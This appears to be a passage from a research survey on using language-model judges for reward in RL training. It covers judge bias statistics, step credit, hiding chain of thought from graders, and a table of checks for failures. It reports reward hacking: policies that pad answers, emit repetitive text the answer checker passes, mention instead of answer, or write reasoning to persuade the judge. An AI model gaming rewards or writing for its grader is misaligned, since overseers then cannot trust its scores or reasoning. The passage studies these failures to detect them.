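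Grading an answer several times reduces a judge's random errors but not the errors it repeats. If a judge gets 20% of verdicts wrong at random, a majority of three verdicts is wrong 10.4% of the time. If it makes the same mistakes each time, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on comparisons between two answers and found that very consistent judges can be badly biased. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect agreement with itself. Yet when each pair was shown in both orders, the share of wins for the first position differed from 50% by 19 percentage points. This bias directly affects methods that compare answers in pairs. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about essay scoring, where it describes judges as "precise about scores that are wrong in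 a judge-specific direction".

Plain agreement with human labels also flatters a judge. If 90% of answers meet a criterion, a judge that passes everything agrees with the labels 90% of the time. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. For the judge that passes everything, κ is zero. Norman and colleagues report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences, corresponds to a κ of about 0.48. Chance cannot explain all of that drop, since their stated chance level of one third would give 0.78. Their agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people rated as ties, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

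Other common statistics can mislead. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) computed a standard reliability coefficient of 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts. Error-free verdicts gave 0.523, so the coefficient reflected the answers rather than the judge's accuracy. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) found that scorers blind to the quality in question still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets. The more useful figures are the false passes and false failures on each criterion, measured on answers whose correct verdicts are known.

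These errors do more damage when the verdict also determines which step gets the blame. With ten criteria, one false pass raises an attempt's DRACO reward by 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, but it can reverse the quality assigned to a step that no other criterion cites. The judge also has to find the right step. If its verdicts were correct 90% of the time and it found the responsible step half the time, it would get both right in only 45% of cases, assuming the two kinds of error were independent.

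Step credit is also vulnerable to judging errors that the group mean would otherwise cancel. Suppose the judge wrongly fails all six attempts on one criterion, and the same criteria apply to all of them. Every reward drops by the same amount, so the attempts' advantages do not change. But the program then divides each advantage among the steps, and in every attempt it treats the step the judge cited as worse than it was. DRACO's self-judge is lenient, which is a milder problem here because the program discards any criterion that no attempt fails.

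Using several judges helps only if the program handles their disagreements sensibly. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each of five judges and found that the choice of judge alone substantially changed the results. A plain average of the judges' scores did not beat the best single judge, but giving more weight to confident judges and leaving disputed answers out of the update did. A similar rule for step credit could keep the attempt's advantage but spread it evenly across the attempt's steps whenever two judges cite different ones. Nobody seems to have tested this.

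### Grading the written reasoning

When a grader scores a model's written reasoning, training can teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not it reflects how the model reaches its answers. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says it hides this reasoning, the chain of thought, from automated graders. Rewards then don't depend directly on how the reasoning reads, which helps keep it informative for anyone who later checks it for signs of trouble.

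This conflicts with much of the case for process grading. A correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning, as in RuCL's triangle problem, and a grader given only the answer will reward the response. Xu and Gao's experiment showed that hiding the reasoning also makes faulty steps harder to find.

For agents that use tools, a rubric can often avoid grading the private reasoning. Opening the right file, reproducing a bug and re-running the tests all show up in the commands and the environment's replies. TRCA grades only changes of this kind, and most of SWE-TRACE's criteria could work the same way. Mathematics leaves fewer traces, so a developer could ask for a written solution as part of the answer and grade that, without showing the judge the earlier reasoning. A policy can still learn to write a solution that looks better than it is, but the developer would not also have trained the private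 reasoning to look good.

The reward can still reinforce reasoning that is hidden from the judge. DRACO, for example, gives the reasoning before a block of code the same advantage as the code, so successful actions would still reinforce the reasoning that preceded them. Hiding the reasoning removes only the direct incentive to persuade the judge. To measure how strong that incentive is, a developer who shows the judge the reasoning could grade a sample of attempts with and without it at several points in training. If scores rise over training only when the judge can read the reasoning, the policy is probably learning to write for the judge.

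### How far a correct result protects the reward

When a verifier exists, basing most of the reward on the outcome, as SWE-TRACE does with its margin, limits how much reward a model can get from any of these tricks. Gates and fixed penalties, such as RUBAS's penalty for an empty reasoning trace, have a similar effect on a single known shortcut.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives a bound that helps show where this protection matters most. When a judge has no reference answer, the gap between apparent and real success is at most 1 minus the accuracy, because the judge cannot approve more than 100% of answers. If 90% of answers are right, approval can exceed accuracy by at most 10 points, but if 30% are right, the gap can reach 70 points. A judge can therefore be fooled most often on hard tasks and early in training, which is also where developers have most reason to add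 shaping. Zhou found the same pattern without any training, when a judge picked the best of several answers in programming and competition mathematics.

Outcome rewards also have loopholes. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, which combined answer checks with double-weighted step scores, the policy began at step 361 to produce long, repetitive texts that the answer checker passed as correct. Training collapsed four steps later. Scoring such answers as wrong did not help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the detection program missed. The run shows that a program which compares only final answers will reward bad text that ends correctly, though not that answer checks alone would have led to the same result. Incomplete software tests have a similar weakness.

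### Which checks would have caught each failure

| Failure | Check | Limit of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Padding, or planning without solving | Plot reward against accuracy and number of steps | Needs some problems with known answers |
| Repetitive answers that pass the answer checker | Track length and repetition among answers marked correct | Gave four steps of warning, so the program must stop training automatically |
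| Mentioning instead of answering | Edit answers before training and compare rewards | Finds only the shortcuts that someone thinks of |
| False credit from the training judge | Regrade with a stronger judge from another family | The stronger judge makes mistakes too |
| Faults that the rubric omits | Compare trained and untrained answers without a rubric | Judges may disagree with one another |
| Consistent bias | Swap the order of answers and count errors on labelled examples | The labels may be wrong, or may not match the policy's later answers |
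| Blame on the wrong step | Insert known errors at different points, or rerun attempts with one step changed | Inserted errors can leave traces, and reruns are slow |
| Reasoning written for the judge | Grade with and without the reasoning | Honest reasoning also helps the judge |

The disagreement in the fifth row can be extreme. On the science answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and another preferred it in 90%.

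Regrading is most informative when repeated throughout training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out criteria during training to curb reward hacking. Every 20 steps, it has both judges grade the policy and tracks the share of criteria that only the training judge passes. The warning sign is a widening gap between the judges, because a judge that is always a little too generous changes the gap only by a constant.

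This takes many calls to expensive judges, and Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs none. They show the policy the rubric *C*, sample ten answers *o* to each prompt *x*, and measure how much less likely the policy would be to write them without the rubric:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,C)}\left[\frac{\log\pi(o\mid x)-\log\pi(o\mid x,C)}{|o|}\right]$$

where |*o*| is the length of the answer in tokens. The value is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write unaided what it would write with the rubric in view. Within each of the four main runs, it correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the score from the three frontier judges. With the weak judge it peaked midway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the real score peaked, while the training reward kept rising to the end.

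The signal can show when a policy has stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria, but not whether those criteria are wrong. With the strong judge, the signal kept improving through the last checkpoint, yet frontier judges that were not given the rubric still preferred the untrained model.
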